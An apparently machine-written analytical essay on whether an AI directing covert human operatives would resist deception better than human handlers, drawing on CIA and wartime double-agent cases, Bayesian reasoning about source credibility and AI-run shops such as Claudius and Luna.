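# Whether an AI directing human operatives would be less easily deceived than a human handler

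## Handlers, false operatives and what an AI sponsor would be

An intelligence service that wants to know what happens inside a foreign ministry or an armed group usually needs a person there, called an operative. The handler is the officer who deals with the operative. The sponsor directs the work and acts on the reports, and has nearly always been an intelligence service. The sponsor seldom sees what the operative sees, so it relies on the reports and whatever it can find to check them against. Services have often kept trusting operatives who invented their reports, or whom the enemy had caught and turned.

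The usual explanations for why handlers are deceived are that their careers depend on the operative, they have put years into the relationship and they hope the reports are true. AI systems have now begun, openly and on a small scale, to hire people and tell them what to do. If such a system directed secret operatives, it might be harder to deceive than a human handler, or it might only be deceived by different things.

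### Running an operative

*Observations on the Double Agent*, a secret CIA article by Begoum, describes the handler's work in detail. It was written about twenty years after the United States entered the Second World War, and the agency released it in 1994. It advises officers who control an operative whom the enemy takes for its own. Such an operative has a handler on each side, so the article covers both handlers.

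A handler gives an operative assignments, training, equipment and a way to communicate. Some handlers meet their operatives face to face and question them at length. When meetings are too dangerous, the two use couriers, secret writing, a radio transmitter or a dead drop, which is a hiding place where one leaves material for the other to collect. The handler provides money and gifts and receives reports in return. The handler also writes up the case for headquarters, where probably no one has met the operative.

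Begoum defines "control" as the handler's capacity to start, change or stop an operative's behaviour through physical or psychological leverage, and treats it as a matter of degree. A handler abroad usually has no police powers, and complete physical control is rare outside wartime. Clumsy pressure on a double agent can drive them to confess to the other side. The handler therefore has to understand the operative and keep testing them, because their motives can change after any one round of tests. Testing is the first of Begoum's twenty rules. The handler should use the polygraph early and again later, look up the people around the operative, follow up leads, examine documents and equipment, arrange surveillance and telephone taps where possible, and analyse the substance of the operative's reports.

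### Doubled operatives and fabricators

A doubled operative appears to serve the sponsor while the sponsor's opponent controls what they do and report. Begoum describes three ways most such cases begin. Someone who works for one service may approach its enemy and offer to turn. A service may catch an enemy operative and get them to keep working under its direction, usually under duress and, in Begoum's view, seldom with a real change of loyalty. Or a service may send out a false volunteer, or recruit likely candidates and wait for the enemy to recruit them too. This last kind of operative is false from the first meeting, so a handler who watches for a change in behaviour will find none.

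A fabricator invents reports or results for personal gain, with no opponent directing them. Begoum does not count fabricators as doubles, since they work for themselves. The two can look much alike to a handler, and the same person can be both in turn. GARBO, a double in the Second World War, invented reports for the Germans on his own before the British recruited him.

Fabricators and doubled operatives deceive a sponsor in different ways. A fabricator works from newspapers, gossip and imagination, and cannot make events agree with the story. A doubled operative has a whole service behind them, which can supply genuine documents, hold its police back, and have a second doubled operative confirm the first one's reports. The fabricator also wants little more than the next payment, while the service behind a double may want the sponsor to believe something in particular, and may wait years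 for the right moment to convey it.

### How a false operative stays credible

The opponent first supplies information that raises the operative's standing, so that the sponsor will accept the later deception. Begoum calls this "build-up material". Most of it can be true but harmless, such as facts the sponsor already knows or could have learned elsewhere. Harmless material alone may not be enough, and Begoum says the Soviet services were willing to sacrifice valuable information to establish an important double agent. The method exploits the way any sponsor checks a source. The sponsor tests the reports it can, finds them accurate, and then trusts the ones it cannot test, which include the lie.

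Small successes have a similar effect. The sponsor asks the operative to empty a dead drop or describe a building, and the operative does it, because the controlling officers have no reason to prevent it. Begoum tells these officers not to supply material beyond what the operative could plausibly have reached, and not to teach skills that the operative needs for the sponsor's assignments, because an unexplained improvement would look suspicious. In general, the operative should do the sponsor's work unaided and take any problems to the sponsor, as a real operative would. The sponsor may then have to reveal another of its people to help.

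A false operative can blame failures on the ordinary hazards of secret work, saying for example that the police were watching the street or that a cousin in the ministry has moved to another post. An honest operative would sometimes say the same, so a missed meeting is weak evidence of deception. Begoum warns that the opponent may stage a security crisis, or have the operative report one that never happened, and advises the handler to examine every such claim.

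The way a sponsor treats an operative shows the opponent how well the deception is going. A sponsor that trusts an operative more tends to provide better communications, a more senior handler, further training and more sensitive questions. Begoum lists these among the signs the opponent can use to judge the sponsor's trust. If the questions turn dull or the handler grows distant, the opponent knows that it must do more to build up the operative's credibility.

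Handlers' personal impressions are a poor defence against false operatives. Begoum suspects that most willing double agents, like confidence tricksters, talk well, stay calm under stress and enjoy secrecy for its own sake. A handler may find such a person wonderful company and start to confide in them.

Some services knowingly keep a false operative to study the opponent's methods, to tie up its staff, or to keep alive a person the opponent has captured. Keeping one is therefore not always a sign of credulity, which here means believing an operative more than the available evidence warrants.

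### The Cuban doubles

The CIA's operations in Cuba show how far such deception can go. On June 6, 1987, Major Florentino Aspillaga Lombard, a Cuban intelligence officer stationed in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and defected to American diplomats. According to the newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta, in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 had worked for Fidel Castro, some from the beginning and others after turning later. The columnists' CIA sources said the agency had passed the double agents' fabrications on to Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

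The usual count of double agents is about four dozen. MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012) attributes it to Brian Latell, a former CIA analyst who wrote a history of Cuban intelligence. Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* gives the same number but over 40 years, which cannot be right, since Castro was a student 40 years before the defection. The Miami Herald reported in September 1987 that Aspillaga claimed to have worked with doubles in at least 55 operations against the CIA. That figure counts operations rather than people, but it suggests a similar scale.

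Defectors have reasons to exaggerate, and not everyone believed Aspillaga. The same Herald article quoted a former American counterintelligence official who thought that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a major intelligence officer and might be misleading his hosts. But Anderson and Van Atta's sources said that the names and dates he supplied bore him out. Cuba also boasted of the affair. Time reported that Cuban state television ran a series that summer in which doubles came forward to expose alleged American spies. The Los Angeles Times article *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* summarised the Cuban version as heroic doubles fooling the CIA for as long as 20 years. American officials answered that Cuba was trying to endanger diplomats, distract its own public and blunt the effect of the defection. The Cuban version was certainly propaganda. But Aspillaga and the government he had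 fled had opposite interests, and they agreed that Cuba had fooled the CIA with doubles for about two decades, although the exact number of doubles is less certain.

Part of the reason so many false operatives lasted so long has nothing to do with psychology. If one opponent controls nearly all the operatives in a country, comparing their reports is useless, because a single office can make them agree. To detect the deception, the sponsor needs an independent source of information that neither the operative nor the opponent can influence. Aspillaga became such a source when he drove across a border. Begoum had already made the general point that a service can accept a case it would otherwise reject if it can get an independent view of the operative.

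A false operative can kill people as well as pass on false information. The Washington Free Beacon recounts that in 2009 a Jordanian whom the CIA believed to be its recruit killed seven of the agency's officers and contractors with a suicide bomb in Afghanistan.

### What an AI sponsor would be

An AI system in the CIA's place might have done better, because it would have had no promotion to protect, no years invested in a favourite source, and perhaps no wish to hear good news from Havana. But it might also have done worse, because it would have known Cuba only through text, images and data, much of which the Cuban authorities could shape, and would have depended on its operatives for any physical task. Developers also train AI models to be helpful to the people they talk to, which may prepare them poorly for dealing with liars. We therefore need to ask which of the handler's biases an AI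 would actually lack, and what weaknesses it would have instead.

An AI sponsor, in this sense, is an AI system that itself decides what human operatives should do, judges their reports and acts on them. It would have to be what developers call an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps with little supervision. An intelligence service whose officers use AI tools is different, because the officers still decide whether to keep paying an operative. An officer may have a model translate reports, summarise a file or flag contradictions, but can ignore those flags for the same reasons as any other handler. Arrangements in which the system recommends and a person approves fall somewhere between, depending on how closely the person checks the recommendations.

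An AI sponsor would also change the organisation around the operative. In an intelligence service, the handler deals with the operative and has to persuade headquarters that the source is worth keeping. A single AI system could both run the operative and make that judgement. It would then have no superior to impress, which removes one motive for defending a bad source. But this would also remove the chance that someone who had never met the operative would review the file with detachment.

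### The nearest existing systems

The closest systems on public record run shops. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The store was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The AI, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. When a task required physical work, it wrote to Andon Labs, whose employees came to restock the shelves.

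Andon Labs posed as Claudius's wholesaler without telling the model, and the email tool could not send real email. The people who ran the project did this for convenience, but a system that knows its suppliers only through messages cannot easily tell when one is fake.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and more machines, in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius gained a customer database, better information about its costs, a web browser and an AI "CEO", a second instance of the same model that set targets and ruled on financial requests. Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that Claudius had to check with a human before buying anything. Staff tried to trick it for fun and sometimes succeeded. The AI systems still needed what Anthropic called "a great deal of human support", partly to deliver and shelve goods and partly to get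 them out of trouble with customers.

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, comes closer to the relation between sponsor and operative because its AI manager directs staff it chose itself. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and put an AI called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to run a profitable shop. Luna chose the goods, prices and opening hours. It advertised jobs online, interviewed applicants by telephone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Sometimes it said it was an AI only if the applicant asked. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers.

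Luna gives instructions and receives news by email and telephone, and can watch the shop through security cameras. In April, PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind its written reasoning and a lighter Google model for its voice. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), from December, shows a screen in the shop with the name Claude Fable 5.2. A study of how Luna treats its staff is therefore a study of more than one model.

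People at Andon Labs still have a role in the businesses its AI systems run. Lichtenberg reports that the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told an editor at the business magazine Fortune that these businesses have no human decision-makers, which is slightly overstated. Andon Labs legally employs the staff at Andon Market and guarantees their pay, and Petersson has said that the lab would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker whose lateness it had long tolerated, people at the lab had prompted the assessment. The Next Web reports that they also reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal themselves.

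A covert AI sponsor would work under different conditions from Luna's at Andon Market. The shop does lawful business at a public address, and its workers have contracts. If one of them claimed that a delivery had never arrived, Luna could check the cameras or ask the lab to send someone. The shop also has no opponent with a state's resources coaching its staff in what to report. A covert sponsor could not sue an operative who took the money and did nothing, and it might have no trusted human to send. Like the CIA in Havana, it would receive messages from people it could not visit.

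## Credulity, and the errors an unbiased mind would also make

A sponsor that knows its operatives only through their reports will sometimes believe a false report even when it reasons well. Before blaming a deception on a handler's ambitions or hopes, we therefore have to ask whether an impartial reader of the same reports would also have believed the operative. If so, removing those ambitions and hopes would not have helped.

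### What counts as credulity

A sponsor is credulous when it trusts an operative more than the evidence warrants, however the case turns out. A handler who becomes certain of an operative after one good report is credulous even if the operative is honest. But if a handler puts the chance of betrayal at 5% and the operative does betray them, the handler may still have judged well, since about one in 20 such operatives should turn out to be disloyal.

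Ordinary trust need not involve any such gap. Nobody can run an operative without some trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trusting anyone means being open to betrayal. Rotter (1980), in *Interpersonal trust, trustworthiness, and gullibility*, defined trust as believing others when there is no clear-cut reason to disbelieve them, and concluded from a series of studies that people who trust more are not more gullible. Psychologists tend to identify gullibility by missed warnings instead. An article from SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, defines it as accepting a false premise in the presence of cues that someone is untrustworthy. Teunisse, Case and colleagues (2020), in *I should have known better*, built a 12-item questionnaire around two traits, being easy to persuade and being insensitive to such cues, and checked it on scam victims and members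 of a sceptics' society. But a sponsor can also be credulous when there are no warnings to miss, by treating weak evidence as strong.

Being deceived also does not prove that someone was credulous. The economist Joel Sobel, in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), counts a message as deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other message the sender could have sent. A receiver who understands the situation correctly and draws the right inference from every message can still be deceived, because the sender knows something the receiver does not. Only a receiver who ignores all messages cannot be deceived, and such a receiver has no use for operatives. Sobel also points out that deception does not require lying. Build-up material can be entirely true, yet every fact in it makes the sponsor more wrong about the operative.

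A sponsor may also knowingly take a risk on a doubtful operative, which is not credulity. Begoum lists four questions to ask about anyone who might serve as a double, including whether the candidate has told everything and whether the service can control their communications. In Begoum's view, one or two bad answers do not rule a candidate out, but the benefits must then be unusually large. Volunteers are "tricky customers", but some of the agency's best operations began with them.

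*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) describes a clear case of credulity from the Second World War, taken from the British official J. C. Masterman. The British had turned a number of German operatives and decided to discredit one of them to make the others look better. They had this operative behave more and more blatantly like someone under British direction. The Germans had the evidence they needed but refused to believe that the operative had been turned.

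### Bayes' rule and the well-supplied double

Mathematics can make "what the evidence warrants" exact. Bayes' rule tells us how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The CIA analyst Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, writes it in terms of odds:

R = P × L

P is the odds in favour of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and R is the odds afterwards. L is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In Zlotnick's example, a foreign army moves troops to a border. If that is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and the odds of war double. If it is equally likely either way, L is 1 and the odds do not change, even if the troop movement looks alarming.

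Zlotnick took part in CIA research that tested the rule on intelligence problems. The analysts judged only L, one item at a time, and a machine stored the odds and did the multiplication. Zlotnick thought this protected the analysts from their own vanity, because nobody had to reaffirm or retract an opinion about the final answer.

The same rule applies to an operative. Suppose that 10% of a sponsor's operatives are false. This is the base rate, the share who are false before the sponsor considers evidence about any particular one, and it gives odds of 1 to 9. The sponsor assumes that a genuine operative's reports check out 80% of the time and a false operative's 20% of the time, since someone who makes things up is sometimes lucky. Each confirmed report then has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 1/4. Five confirmed reports multiply the odds by 1/4 five times, from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 9,216,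 and the sponsor concludes that the operative has about a 0.01% chance of being false.

The arithmetic is correct, and the 20% may be about right for a fabricator. But if the service behind a doubled operative supplies enough true material for 80% of the reports to check out, a confirmed report is equally likely from a genuine operative and a false one. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability that the operative is false is still 10% after five confirmed reports, or fifty. The sponsor has understated the danger by a factor of more than 900. The error came entirely from a wrong model of the opponent, not from ambition, affection or hope.

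Whether this was credulity depends on whether the sponsor had reason to expect a better-supplied opponent. The CIA had some reason, because of what Begoum had told its officers about Soviet methods.

The opponent also chooses how often a false operative's reports check out, and it can choose with the sponsor's reasoning in mind. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In the model, people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so an enemy can gain by behaving like a friend for a while and then exploiting the trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) found a similar pattern in a model of spying. A spy with secret information about a target delays using it to seem ignorant, and the target grows less careful. An opponent who leaves a sponsor's dead drops alone for years may be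 doing the same.

Begoum describes a volunteer who arrives with secrets so sensitive that the other service would surely never give them away. The volunteer may be telling the truth or may be a provocation, Begoum says, and the person's manner may offer a clue. The sponsor's whole estimate of L depends on that "surely", which often rests on what the sponsor's own side would be willing to sacrifice. Begoum therefore tells officers to look at the operation from the opponent's position without assuming that the opponent shares their own service's motives and methods. An AI sponsor would need the same advice, because its ideas about what a security service would never do would come from whatever it had read.

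A small doubt about the model changes the result considerably. Suppose that 10% of operatives are still false, but that one in ten of these has a generous service behind them and the rest are ordinary fabricators whose reports check out 20% of the time. One confirmed report lowers the chance that the operative is false from 10% to about 3.5%, and three lower it to about 1.3%. Further confirmed reports cannot push it below about 1.1%, a hundred times the naive figure. The early reports rule out most of the fabricators, and confirmed reports cannot expose the false operatives who remain. Zlotnick called the general problem nonindependence, meaning that the value of an item of evidence can depend on the items that came before it. A sponsor that multiplies by 1/4 for each of five confirmed reports treats them as independent, although a single decision by the opponent to supply good material could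 explain all five.

An operative's loyalty can also change over time. Some of the Cuban operatives began as genuine and turned later, and their reports from before the turn are no evidence about what came after it. Zlotnick noticed the same problem in estimates of government policy, where a public assurance given in summer may mean little by autumn. An operative's long record of good service may therefore partly reflect a loyalty that has since changed.

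### The price of a stricter test

A sponsor that has learned to worry about false operatives will be tempted to demand more proof. Suppose it has 90 genuine operatives and 10 false ones and, as originally assumed, reports check out 80% of the time for the genuine and 20% for the false. If the sponsor keeps everyone with at least three confirmed reports out of five, it loses about five genuine operatives and keeps, on average, fewer than one false one. If it requires five out of five, it keeps practically no false operatives but also rejects about 60 of the 90 genuine ones. Wrongly rejecting someone can do severe harm. The CIA imprisoned Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector, for years before accepting that he was genuine.

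The stricter test does not help against an opponent who matches the 80% rate. Requiring five out of five still discards about 60 genuine operatives, and it discards false ones at the same rate, so 10% of those who remain are still false. Only evidence that differs between the two groups can lower that share, and it usually has to come from an independent source such as Aspillaga.

How sure the sponsor must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that trusting a genuine operative with a task gains the sponsor some amount, and trusting a false one loses it nine times as much. The sponsor should then go ahead only if the chance that the operative is false is below 10%. If the loss would be four times the gain, it can go ahead at anything below 20%. A sponsor that believes the mistaken figure of 0.01% will accept a gamble in which the possible loss is 9,000 times the gain, when the true odds justify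 only nine times. It will let the operative into a base without a search, or hand over the names of other operatives. An opponent waiting to exploit that trust needs the sponsor to be very sure, because a sponsor that was merely hopeful would hold something back.

### When the best records belong to the worst operatives

So far the false operatives have looked at most as good as the genuine ones. But they can easily look better, because real tasks often fail and a fabricator can report success every time.

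Suppose again that a sponsor has 100 operatives. Ninety are genuine and succeed in half of their tasks. Ten are fabricators who do nothing and report success 95% of the time. The sponsor can't check the reports, so it gives everyone five tasks and looks for perfect records. About 2.8 of the genuine operatives will succeed in all five tasks (90 × 0.5⁵), and about 7.7 of the fabricators will report five successes (10 × 0.95⁵). So about 73% of the operatives with perfect records are fabricators.

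The sponsor would naturally give the most important task to one of these stars. The chance that the star actually carries it out is about 13%, because only 27% of the stars are genuine and a genuine operative succeeds half the time. An operative picked at random would have had a 45% chance. Choosing on results has given the sponsor much worse operatives than choosing at random would have, and again this happened without anyone wanting to be fooled.

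A milder version of this happens even when nobody lies. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied what happens when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, but the winning estimate is still too high on average, because an option is more likely to win if its estimate happens to be too high. In their simplest illustration, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short by 0.85. With ten options the figure rises to about 1.5. Even if every operative is honest, a sponsor choosing from a large network should therefore expect its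 favourite to fall further short of its estimate than a sponsor choosing from three should.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the choice may be good and only the forecast too optimistic. This is true of Smith and Winkler's illustration, where all three options are equally good and it does not matter which one the chooser takes. The sponsor with the ten fabricators is worse off because the fabricators inflate their own scores. Its errors are therefore not scattered randomly around the truth, and it both overrates its favourites and picks the wrong people.

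Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to estimate beforehand how good such options usually are, then use Bayes' rule to adjust each measured value towards that estimate. A sponsor that knows the rates in the example can do the equivalent. Each reported success multiplies the odds of fabrication by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Each admitted failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, or one tenth, because fabricators rarely admit failure.

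| Successes reported out of five | Genuine operatives | Fabricators | Share who are fabricators | Chance the next task really gets done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 2.8 | 7.7 | 73% | 13% |
| Four | 14.1 | 2.0 | 13% | 44% |
| Three | 28.1 | 0.2 | under 1% | 50% |

The sponsor should therefore pass over the people with perfect records and give the important task to someone who has admitted to two failures. This requires knowledge of the rates but no insight into character, and it works only until the fabricators hear of it. Once they start to report failure half the time, their records look like everyone else's, and the sponsor is back to the base rate of 10%.

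The right correction also depends on what the sponsor wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, distinguishes picking the wrong option from misjudging how much the chosen option is worth, and shows that the best correction differs with the aim. A sponsor deciding whom to send needs only the right ranking, but one deciding whether to act on a favourite operative's reports needs to know how far to believe that operative. The risk of overrating an operative is greater if the same judgement is used for both choosing and evaluating. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) traces inflated forecasts to the use of one model both to choose a policy and to evaluate it. An AI system that selected its operatives and then graded them would be in that position, and could overrate them even without vanity.

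### Formulas, experts and the missing outcomes

Heuer separates biases that come from self-interest, ideology or a person's role in an organisation from cognitive biases, which come from the way the mind handles information and affect even people with nothing to gain. An AI sponsor without a career might escape the biases that come from self-interest. That would help in cases like the one Masterman described, where the evidence had reached the sponsor but somebody had reasons not to see it, and in cases where an officer explains away a failed polygraph or no one wants to raise a contradiction in the file. It would not help a sponsor if the evidence itself looked good.

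Even in the German case, we cannot be sure that motives were to blame. Heuer offers it as an example of people fitting new information into what they already believe, and admits that it is hard to show that a given historical mistake had a particular psychological cause. Heuer also describes how analysts receive information in small pieces and compare each day's report with the previous day's, a habit that has more to do with workload than with wishes. No single piece is enough to change their minds, and they rarely go back over the whole. A machine could easily reread the entire file every morning if the file was short enough to process at once, but the history of Anthropic's office shop was too long for that.

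Good general evidence supports taking judgements of this kind away from experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs up a case, with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule or formula combines the same sort of facts. The formulas did at least as well nearly every time. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's later summary of the research, which says that of 136 studies across many fields, no more than 5% found the expert's informal method more accurate. Part of the reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts; it is also unaffected by an operative's charm.

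The advantage is often modest and does not appear everywhere. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely better than doctors' judgement. There was usually a trade-off, and no rule in the review both missed fewer cases than the doctors did and cleared more people of having the disease. A sponsor faces the same trade-off between keeping false operatives and losing genuine ones, and using a formula does not remove it.

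An AI sponsor also might not judge mechanically. A language model that reads a file and gives a verdict is working more like Meehl's clinicians than like a formula. Its developers could have it estimate a likelihood ratio for each report and leave the multiplication to an ordinary program, much as Zlotnick's analysts did. That would prevent mistakes in combining the evidence, but the estimates would still be matters of opinion, and they could be circular. Zlotnick observed that an analyst's view of whether a report is accurate depends on what the analyst already believes. In 1962, people who thought the Soviet Union would never ship missiles to Cuba were slow to believe refugees who said they had seen some. That is sound reasoning up to a point, since unlikely claims need better evidence. But even a sponsor that doesn't care who is right could discount a warning because it trusts the operative,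 and then trust the operative more because no credible warning has come in, which counts the same belief twice.

The larger obstacle is that a formula needs numbers from cases whose outcomes are known. Meehl's kind of comparison is possible because researchers eventually learn whether the patient recovered and can see which method was closer. Zlotnick reported that practical intelligence officers longed for evidence whose value they could look up in actuarial statistics, and thought that more of it would help them more than any formal logic. But a sponsor of secret operatives seldom learns how its cases really turned out. If the CIA had tried in 1986 to calculate how often false operatives in Cuba gave reports that checked out, it would have counted most of its double agents as genuine.

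The cases it did know about would have misled it too. A service learns how false operatives behave mainly from those it has caught, and it catches the clumsy and the badly supplied more often than the rest. The assumption that only 20% of a false operative's reports check out could accurately summarize every false operative in the archive and still be too low for those who were never caught. An AI sponsor that learned from that archive with perfect impartiality would be better prepared for the kinds of deception the service had caught than for those it had missed.

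## Career stakes

A handler whose promotion depends on an operative has a reason to trust them that is unrelated to the evidence. One argument for an AI sponsor is that handlers go on believing false operatives because exposure would damage their own careers, and an AI, having no career, would lack this source of credulity. We can test the claim about handlers against wartime records and the complaints of former officers. But an AI may have something like a career, depending on who runs it and how they judge its work.

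### The handler's incentives

Economists call this kind of conflict a principal-agent problem. The service, as the principal, hires the handler to act on its behalf but cannot see everything the handler sees or does, and the two want somewhat different things. The service tends to reward handlers for having productive operatives, because recruits and reports are easier to count than to verify. But if an operative is false, most of the damage falls on the service and the people who act on the reports.

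Suppose a handler thinks there is a 40% chance that an operative is false. Over the next year, a genuine operative would bring the service 1 unit of benefit, and a false one would do it 4 units of harm. The service should stop trusting the operative, because continuing would lose it 1 unit on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4). But the handler gets 1 unit of credit for each year the operative stays on the books, and loses 10 if the operative is exposed as false. If a false operative has a 10% chance of exposure in a year, the handler's expected penalty is only 0.4 units (0.4 × 0.1 × 10), so the handler benefits from keeping the operative. The handler would do better to drop the operative only if that chance of exposure were above 25%.

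Harsher penalties may not help. Suppose the handler now knows that the operative is false, and the service punishes a confession as severely as a discovery. Confessing makes the penalty certain, while silence carries only a 10% chance of it this year, so silence is better for the handler however large the penalty is. The risk adds up over the years, but the handler may have moved to another post by the time the operative is exposed.

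Begoum describes how an opponent can use this fear. When a case is about to end anyway, the double agent can tell the deceived handler the truth, point out that the handler's "name will be mud" at headquarters, and suggest changing sides. That offer becomes more attractive the more severely a service punishes handlers for being fooled.

The handler in the example suspects the truth but keeps quiet, so headquarters trusts the operative too much. Other handlers may sincerely believe in their operatives, perhaps because they have never looked very hard. An AI sponsor that ran its own operatives would have nobody to hide its doubts from, but it could still fail to suspect an operative who was deceiving it.

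### GARBO as the Germans saw him

During the Second World War, Karl-Erich Kühlenthal was a senior officer in Madrid for the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. His office ran the Spaniard Juan Pujol García, whom the British knew as GARBO.

Kühlenthal had a lot to gain from a good source. With strong backing from Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of the Abwehr, he had effectively displaced the official head of German intelligence in Spain, and Berlin thought highly of his reports. He also had more to lose than most officers because he had a Jewish grandmother. Canaris had obtained a certificate for him in 1941 that declared him Aryan, but Canaris lost his post in February 1944. By the time of the Normandy landings, Kühlenthal was without his protector and may have needed his reputation more than ever.

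Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, tells the story from the British side. He wrote the book as an internal report in 1945, after helping to supervise the double agents. Pujol offered to spy for Britain in January 1941, but British officials turned him down. He then offered himself to the Germans, intending to deceive them. In July he left Madrid, supposedly for England, with secret ink, money and a list of questions, but he stopped in Lisbon. For nine months he wrote letters about Britain using a guidebook, a map, an old railway timetable and whatever he could find on Portuguese bookstalls. He also invented three helpers, in the west of England, Glasgow and Liverpool. In April 1942 the British smuggled him to England and took over the case.

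A careful reader could have caught some of Pujol's mistakes. He could not convert pence into shillings or shillings into pounds, so his helpers' expense accounts made little sense. He also reported a large, nonexistent convoy leaving Liverpool for Malta, which the Germans made elaborate preparations to intercept.

The imaginary helper in Liverpool later became a problem, because a real person there would have seen too much of the preparations for the invasion of North Africa. The British invented a long illness and then a death for him, and placed a death notice in the Liverpool Daily Post. The Germans sent their sympathy to the widow. The network kept growing. According to The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*, it eventually sent reports from Britain, North Africa and Canada, and Pujol worked on the deceptions with a British handler, Tomás Harris.

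On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, GARBO told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would soon come in the Pas de Calais, further up the coast. He claimed that Britain had held 75 divisions on the day of the landings, when the real number was about 50. Two days later Berlin told Madrid that events had confirmed every report from his network in the past week. According to Masterman, the Germans kept about seven divisions near Calais for a fortnight when they might have sent them to Normandy, though GARBO was only one part of the deception.

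The second landing never came, which should have counted against Pujol, but the Germans apparently concluded that the Allies had planned it and then dropped it because Normandy had gone so well. They awarded him the Iron Cross. After the war he visited his German contacts in Madrid, and in his account, *With the Nazi spies again*, he calls the visit final proof that they had never found him out.

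At least one Abwehr officer, Johann Jebsen, may have known that GARBO's helpers were fictitious. Jebsen had begun to help the British from Lisbon, and *A forensic Survey* says he did know. Masterman, who calls him ARTIST, says more cautiously that Jebsen gave the British details that would have let them capture GARBO if they had not already controlled him. When no arrest followed, Jebsen could have inferred that GARBO was under British control. Harris was worried enough in February 1944 to advise against using GARBO in the Normandy deception. In early May the British learned that the Germans had tricked Jebsen into leaving Portugal and taken him to Germany. Masterman thinks the landings came before Jebsen's captors could work out what he knew.

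None of this proves that Kühlenthal received a warning and buried it. An officer with no career at stake might have questioned the expense accounts, but only if they understood British money. The reports of June 1944 were harder to doubt. GARBO had correctly identified real units that then arrived in France, and the Germans could confirm this by questioning prisoners. That made his reports about the imaginary army still in England look reliable too. Kühlenthal could not easily check them against other sources, because Britain controlled almost the whole German network there.

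### What the Abwehr's officers were protecting

The Abwehr's general habits are better evidence that careers mattered. Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run operatives, and the officer's prestige, and presumably income, depended on how good those operatives seemed. Masterman says that when Berlin doubted one of Britain's double agents, the agent's chief defender was always the Abwehr officer who ran them.

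The British also tried to get the Germans to recruit people who looked ideal, such as an Englishman with business interests in Germany and a grudge against his government. The Germans rarely recruited them, yet they had great faith in some rather poor operatives they had found themselves. If the Abwehr had simply been gullible, it should have trusted both groups. Its officers may have had good reasons to distrust convenient strangers, but that does not explain their confidence in their own recruits.

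Money could strengthen the motive. In 1941 a double agent called TRICYCLE told the Abwehr in Lisbon that he knew a rich man in the London theatre business who wanted to build up savings in America. The Germans agreed to pay TRICYCLE in dollars, in exchange for £20,000 that the man would hand to someone of their choice in England. They chose TATE, also a double agent, who reported that he had received the pounds. The British kept the dollars that reached them, after Abwehr officials had apparently taken a good share for themselves. After that the officers in Lisbon defended TRICYCLE whenever Berlin grew suspicious. Masterman adds that information obtained after the war supported his suspicion that some of them had deliberately ignored the warning signs because they thought it was better for them to have disloyal operatives than none.

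The Abwehr's reorganisation in 1944 alarmed the British. Masterman thought that if it had come earlier, the newcomers would probably have swept away much that Britain wanted to preserve. He does not say exactly why, but the new officers' reputations would not have depended on GARBO or TRICYCLE. An AI sponsor could assess every case as a newcomer would.

But handlers also become attached to their operatives without such rewards, so removing career stakes would not make every handler impartial. Although the British controlled their double agents centrally, a keen handler could still become obsessed with the importance of a case and resist sacrificing it for the system as a whole. Masterman says such handlers had the best of motives. The British encouraged the closeness that caused this, because the most useful suggestions usually came from handlers who identified completely with their double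 agents.

Officers at headquarters can also have a large stake in an operative they have never met, so they are not always more detached than the handler. Reinhard Gehlen, who directed German intelligence on the Soviet army, relied heavily on a network run by Richard Kauder, which sent 10,700 cables between 1942 and 1944. Its apparent success helped Gehlen build a reputation and a postwar career. British and Soviet investigators later tried to find out whom Kauder had really served, but never reached a clear answer.

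### Rewarding the number of recruits

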